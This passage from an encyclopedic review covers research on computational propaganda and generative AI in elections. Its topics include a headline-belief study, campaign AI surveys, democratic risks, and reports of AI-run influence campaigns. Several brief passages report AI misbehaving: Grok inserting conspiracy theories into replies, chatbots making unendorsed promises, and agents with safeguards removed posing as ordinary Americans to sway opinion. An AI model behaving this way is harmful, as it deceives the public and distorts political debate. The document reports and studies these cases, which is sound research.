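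Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024), in *When politics trumps truth*, showed American adults 16 headlines in 2020. Eight were about Donald Trump, some favorable and some hostile, and the rest were filler. Most participants saw a mixture of real Trump headlines and ones the researchers had invented, such as "Trump Beats Grandmaster Chess Champion". A control group saw only real ones. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely each headline was to be true and how likely they were to share it. The team explored the data from 632 people, registered its predictions, and then tested them on another 1,176. The second sample gave these differences in average ratings among Trump's supporters and opponents:

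| Rating | Real minus invented | Politically welcome minus unwelcome | Invented but welcome minus real but unwelcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.51 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Intention to share | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The last column is the effect of political fit minus the effect of truth, apart from rounding. It is positive, so people on average found an invented headline that suited their politics more believable than a true one that didn't. Education made little difference, and people who did well on a test of analytic reasoning showed the bias too. The bias was strongest in people who thought their own side more objective than the other. Rejecting unwelcome true headlines was a bigger problem than believing welcome invented ones, since political fit moved belief by 1.27 points for true headlines and 1.07 for invented ones.

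The size of the truth effect depends heavily on how plausible the fake headlines are. The supplement to *When Politics Trumps Truth*, by Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues, reports that people in the first sample rated real headlines 0.84 points higher than the most far-fetched fake ones, but only 0.14 points higher than the more plausible ones. A different mix of fake headlines would have changed the comparison between politics and truth. Every political headline also concerned Trump, about whom Americans had unusually firm opinions, and the study recorded what people said they would share, which may differ from what they do online.

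Other research gives a more favorable picture. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by a wide margin (1.12 standard deviations). Political fit made them more skeptical of unwelcome news but had no significant effect on their ability to tell true news from false. These findings can be reconciled with Schwalbe's, since someone can rate every unwelcome headline a point lower and still rate the true ones above the false ones. The two still differ on how much a headline's truth affects people's judgments. Stanford's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* attributes the contrast with earlier experiments partly to method, as Schwalbe's team invented its false headlines, left out the news sources and hid the purpose of the study.

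Most of Woolley's proposals deal with the supply of false posts, but removing those posts does not help readers who reject true ones.

### Proposals and objections

One proposal for dealing with bots was to use election law. In 2018 Howard, Woolley and the legal scholar Ryan Calo published an article that Woolley lists in his CV as *Campaign bots and the law*. They argued that bots could help a campaign coordinate secretly with outside groups, solicit money or votes illegally, or evade disclosure rules. For example, an outside group allowed to spend freely on its own might program its bots to repeat whatever a candidate's bots post. Campaign finance law can be applied without ruling on whether a message is true, but an enforcer would still have to find out who owned the bots, which researchers had mostly failed to do in 2016.

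Proposals about content raise First Amendment problems much sooner. The Institute for the Future series recommended adapting "current First Amendment prohibitions on hate speech" to online platforms, but no such prohibitions exist. The First Amendment restrains the government and protects most hateful speech, with narrow exceptions such as threats and incitement. The series also proposed changing the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for what users post. Platforms facing lawsuits might well delete lawful posts to be safe. *The Reality Game* called for laws against selling political advertisements that target minorities with misinformation, which would require someone to decide what counts as misinformation. By 2023 Woolley was more cautious about such judgments, and told Hendrix that ratings of good and bad news sites can never be free of bias.

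Goodwin and colleagues wanted the government and the platforms to treat paid political posts by influencers as professional electioneering, with standard disclosure. Influencers would have to reveal who paid them, but the rule wouldn't restrict their opinions. The former FEC member told the team that commissioners disagreed even about disclosure, because naming a sponsor could expose a speaker to intimidation and so deter political speech. This objection seems weaker for paid contractors than for volunteers. But many influencers are volunteers, and a rule that covered only cash payments would miss those whom campaigns reward with access.

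To moderate a private group, a messaging company has to read its messages or have members report them. Scanning every message would expose the dissidents and minorities who rely on these apps to speak freely. In a 2021 policy paper for the Brookings Institution, Jacob Gursky and Woolley argued that companies could counter disinformation without weakening encryption. They favored measures based on metadata, the information about a message other than its content, and cited WhatsApp's forwarding limits as a promising example. However, the lab's informants in India said these limits had protected the BJP's network from its competitors.

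## Generative AI: warnings, field research and events, 2023 to 2026

Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, became one of Woolley's main subjects soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He still holds the view he argued in *The Reality Game*, that the danger lies with people who misuse tools. His later warnings are about what generative AI lets those people do.

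*Political Machines* (Martin, Jackson and colleagues, 2024), a report Woolley co-wrote, listed the rapid production of disinformation, "hyper-targeted" messages and deepfakes of politicians as common concerns. In July 2024, Woolley and Trauthig (2024) wrote in *Self-Regulation Won’t Prevent Problematic Political Uses of Generative AI* that campaigns could customize language models to address minority voters in many languages and with a good deal of cultural nuance. They added that AI-run accounts could carry X's blue checkmark, and that voters would probably not always know when they were talking to a machine. They expected more manipulative uses after 2024. A Democratic consultant named Craig told them, "The really extremely bad stuff is coming in 2026."

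### What campaigns used AI for in 2024

*Political Machines* draws on interviews from January to April 2024. *How Are Political Campaigners in the US Using Generative AI?* (Hendrix, 2024) lists the 21 interviewees: eight Democratic and four Republican consultants, three vendors of political AI tools, a candidate, a digital organizer and four specialists in law, technology, extremism and platform safety.

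Most of the uses they described were routine. Analysts uploaded spreadsheets to ChatGPT and asked it for an initial analysis. Jackson and Martin (2024), who helped write the report, concluded in *Forget Deepfakes* that the press had paid too much attention to AI's ability to make content and too little to its ability to collect and summarize what voters say.

Their main example is Ashley, an AI robocaller that telephoned voters for the candidate Shamaine Daniels. Ashley could ask open-ended questions, and software transcribed the calls and summarized them in a short list of points. Daniels said that a two-question poll had cost $15,000 in 2023 and that Ashley cost much less. She thought that with such a tool in earlier races she might have run on a quite different platform. But Ashley's longest conversation lasted about three minutes, and one consultant said that any technique everybody uses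 tends to become spam. Others doubted that campaigns, which have no permanent staff, would adopt AI quickly.

None of the interviewees admitted to using AI for manipulation, but most worried that their opponents would. Consultants have little reason to confess to a researcher, so these answers don't show whether manipulation was common. The interviews are better evidence of how people in the trade saw its rules. Most said they followed unwritten rules against using false content, misleading people about how to vote, and holding AI conversations with voters without telling them. Most also doubted that these rules would last once a campaign broke them and benefited.

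### The case against self-regulation

Woolley and Trauthig based their Lawfare argument on that doubt. They argued that campaigns want to win and fear falling behind, so they will use whatever works. Breaking the unwritten rules carries no penalty, and anonymity on most platforms makes breaches hard to notice. Consultants also disagree about what the rules are. Some were excited about AI avatars that would speak for a busy candidate, while others called them misleading. Company policies had not prevented political misuse either. OpenAI barred political campaigning with ChatGPT, yet Robert Kennedy's presidential campaign built a chatbot on related Microsoft technology, and groups in Russia, China, Israel and Iran used OpenAI's tools for disinformation. However, OpenAI itself found and disclosed those groups, which is some evidence that company oversight can work.

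They wanted Congress to pass two bills. The AI Transparency in Elections Act would require disclaimers on political communications that AI had substantially generated, and the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would prohibit "materially deceptive" political ads made with AI. They also wanted the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the FEC to stop disputing which of them was in charge and to penalize violations consistently. They sought further rules to cover AI in fundraising and to require campaigns to disclose when they use AI to collect and analyze data. They opposed an outright ban on AI in politics and preferred to punish voter suppression, fraud, defamation and incitement.

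Woolley and Trauthig's proposals are partly inconsistent. They say that regulators can avoid ruling on disinformation by concentrating on clearly illegal uses, but someone would still have to decide which ads are materially deceptive. Disclosing the use of AI for data analysis also seems unlikely to help much. If nearly every campaign asks a chatbot to summarize its spreadsheets, voters learn almost nothing from a notice saying so. There is better precedent for punishing the harm, as they prefer. In January 2024, robocalls in New Hampshire used a synthetic version of Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting, and prosecutors charged the consultant behind them under voter suppression laws that were not specific to AI.

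Congress had still passed no law on AI in elections by the midterms of November 2026, according to Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*. Meanwhile, AI had become routine in the business. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a survey by the American consultants' association, compares 213 members in March 2026 with 200 a year earlier:

| Share of members who | 2025 | 2026 |
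|---|---|---|
| use AI for work at least daily | 34% | 57% |
| use it at least weekly | 59% | 83% |
| want government to take the lead on standards | 45% | 44% |
| want the industry to regulate itself | 43% | 49% |
| find a disclosed AI recording of a candidate's printed words ethical | 42% | 48% |
| find the same recording ethical without disclosure | 10% | 14% |
| find undisclosed AI-made voter testimonials ethical | 3% | 5% |

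The most valued uses were still drafting internal documents and summarizing large amounts of text. Thirty-eight percent had tried agents, AI tools that carry out several steps on their own, but only 13 percent used them regularly. About two-thirds wanted more government regulation, though slightly more of them wanted industry to lead than wanted government to. The small shifts in the lower rows are within the margin of error of nearly seven points, and members who like AI may have been more willing to answer a survey about it.

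The ethics answers partly support Woolley and Trauthig. Almost everyone condemned fake testimonials, but members split nearly evenly over the disclosed recording, and an industry can hardly enforce a rule it has not agreed on. Concern about deepfakes also didn't stop campaigns from making AI-generated ads. By October 2026, they had spent more than $137 million on such ads during the midterm cycle (Walker, 2026, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*). The vast majority came from Republican campaigns and put Democratic opponents in invented scenes. In 2024, consultants on federal races had told Woolley's team they were reluctant to use AI in front of voters. Craig was right that 2026 would bring more of this use, but spending doesn't show how many viewers the ads fooled.

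### From election scares to slower risks

By October 2025 Woolley's emphasis had changed. In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) argued that attention should move to longer-term risks now that the 2024 elections were over. The essay also appeared in Spanish as *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia* (Jackson and Woolley, 2026). They conceded that events had favored the skeptics. AI had made misleading content easier to produce, but they argued that extra volume adds little on an internet that is already full, and that persuading people of what they already believe doesn't require sophisticated technology.

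This is a large concession from Woolley, whose account of bots depended heavily on volume. He could reply that likes and shares raise a post's count even if nobody reads it, while an article needs a reader, but the essay does not draw that distinction. He and Jackson were also still writing about elections, and published an analysis in The Guardian of how AI threatens them on 9 October 2025, the day they recorded a podcast with Laczó (2025), *Will AI Crack the Foundations of Democracy?*

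Jackson and Woolley's first worry is that AI will replace the exchange between politicians and the public. They point to 2017, when the FCC asked for comments on repealing net neutrality and received 22 million. About a third came from automated accounts that telecommunications companies had set up, and another third from a single computer science student. Politicians might also come to rely on simulated voters instead of polls. Jackson and Woolley contrast this with an experiment in which 500 American voters discussed divisive issues in person. Their views moved closer together, and they became less hostile to the other party.

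The experiment is good evidence for deliberation but weak evidence about AI, since campaigns rarely deliberated with voters before AI existed. Daniels believed that Ashley let her hear more from voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes AI text messages that campaigns were using by late 2026 to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. In *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, Bayar (2026) warns that a chatbot may make promises the campaign doesn't endorse.

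The second risk is economic. Jackson and Woolley cite research that inequality is a strong predictor of democratic decline, even in old democracies. They argue that wealthy elites tolerate demands for redistribution partly because they need an educated workforce. If AI can do that work, or elites believe it can, workers lose their bargaining power and democracy may survive only as a façade.

The third concerns news. Chatbots and AI summaries answer readers' questions with material from news sites, so fewer readers visit those sites, which lose revenue. Only people can interview witnesses, so some reporting would stop. A few companies would gain more control over what people read. Jackson and Woolley mention Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, which had inserted conspiracy theories about South Africa into replies to unrelated questions, and the Chinese model DeepSeek, which refused to discuss the Tiananmen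 massacre.

Their remedies are sensible but thin. They want governments to adopt AI more slowly, as Pennsylvania did with a pilot program for state employees, and to audit it for risks and human rights. They mention tax and labor policies against inequality, and public or philanthropic money for journalism, with little detail on either. They say political will is missing because policymakers are either charmed by AI's economic promise or afraid of losing a race to rival governments. They want policymakers to listen less to the industry and more to social scientists and humanists.

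### How the essay's premises have aged

Jackson and Woolley treat AI as a "normal technology", a phrase from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They mean that people decide how societies use AI and that its effects depend on those decisions. They also say its usefulness is uncertain and its serious risks are years or decades away.

Their doubt about usefulness is out of date. They based it partly on a 2025 paper by Apple researchers suggesting that AI models give up quickly on hard problems. By late 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and were doing long software jobs with little supervision. The claim about human decisions holds up better, but it fits almost any speed of progress.

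The evidence on timing is mixed. Daily use among consultants rose by 23 points in under a year, rather than over decades. But Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which only 8 percent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Voters and institutions may change their habits much more slowly than the technology improves.

Most of the argument holds without these premises. An AI summary only has to be good enough that readers don't click through, so the threat to news doesn't depend on AI being weak or slow to develop. Campaigns can use existing chatbots instead of listening to voters. The economic risk is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI's usefulness is uncertain, because AI that can replace skilled workers must be very useful. Fast progress makes that risk more serious and leaves less time for the slow pilots and public debate that Jackson and Woolley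 recommend.

They call catastrophic risks, such as AI that escapes human control, real but often sensationalized, and complain that such talk crowds out attention to gradual change. Their scenario assumes that fears of uncontrolled AI do not come true over the next two decades. That assumption made it easier to isolate the political risks, but governments can rely on it less the faster AI advances.

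### Six countries

Woolley's next large field study, *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism* (Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley, 2026), analyzed 93 interviews about how political elites use generative AI in Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey, all countries where democracy has weakened. Local political, economic and social conditions shaped adoption more than AI's technical capacities did. Elites added AI to the propaganda methods they already had, including bots, voice clones and "cheapfakes", which are deceptive edits made with simple tools.

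The finding fits Woolley's older view that the people matter more than the software. It also fits *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India which argues that a focus on hostile deception hides much of what people in politics do with AI. The six-country comparison is limited, however, because political elites in all six could use broadly similar AI tools, so differences between the countries were always likely to come from local conditions. To see what better AI does, a researcher would have to follow the same countries as the tools improve.

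### Does AI make propaganda more effective at scale?

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a study of a propaganda site with ties to Russia, provides the best evidence from a real campaign. Two of its authors, Linvill and Warren, also worked on the Storm-1516 study. After the site started using AI tools, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey, people found the AI-assisted articles as persuasive as the older ones. But because the researchers chose what participants read, the survey doesn't show whether the larger output attracted more readers.

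A year later, reports emerged of AI running the accounts as well. In the New York Times investigation *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported that operators in Iran, China and Israel had built agents from freely available Chinese models, usually with the safeguards off. Unnamed US officials said this was one of the first times such agents had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating posts. A syndicated version, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), reported that the Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans, tagged journalists and politicians, and had nearly 80,000 followers.

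These accounts resemble the ones Woolley had warned about two years earlier, though the newspaper described them as crude. His work on bought followers shows that a follower count is a weak measure of influence. One of the Israeli cases is less automated than it first appears. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents* reports that IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, told the Times it had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked, and the company said their comments had little success. IntelEye also maintains that it was doing defensive research, so it has an interest in making the accounts sound harmless.

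Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that fears about AI and elections are overblown because mass persuasion is hard with any tool. They cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another study, an eight-month online campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters had only small effects on turnout. They also argue that AI-driven targeting has proved less effective than people assume, and that party loyalty and social background influence votes much more.

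This is strong evidence against the idea that more or better-tailored ads will swing elections. It is weaker evidence against Woolley, who mostly claims that propaganda changes what looks popular and drives people out of public debate. The experiments also tested messages and ads made by people. A fake community that talks to a person for months could work differently, though nobody has shown that it does. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) agree that AI caused no catastrophe in 2024 but say there is too little data for firm conclusions. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, written after the Times investigation, DiResta (2026) still treats the effect on public opinion as an open question, but accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns.

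The most serious version of the scale warning concerns AI swarms, large groups of AI-run accounts that coordinate and adapt with little human direction. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Christakis and colleagues, 2025) warned that language models and autonomous agents would give influence campaigns unprecedented scale and precision, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) published the argument in *Science* in January 2026. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Africa, reported no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale. This finding carries some weight because Daniel Thilo Schroeder and Jonas Kunst, who wrote the paper with a new group of co-authors, had helped to issue the earlier warning.

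It does not contradict the Times. By the Africa paper's definition, a swarm needs many agents with lasting identities that coordinate, adapt to events and divide the work among themselves. The Iranian and Chinese campaigns had many agents and some coordination, but the published reports don't establish that the agents learned from the response or reassigned tasks. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed teams to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and judgment and AI supplying translation and volume. Some such teams already exist. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that used AI behind invented journalists and a think tank.

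Even a capable swarm would not directly reach most people in the United Nations telecommunications agency's Africa region, where only 36 percent used the internet in 2025. But those who are online include many journalists, officials and religious leaders, whose posts feed radio talk shows and word of mouth. Schroeder and colleagues worry that these people will mistake a synthetic consensus for public opinion and pass it on, much as Woolley says reporters did with trending topics.
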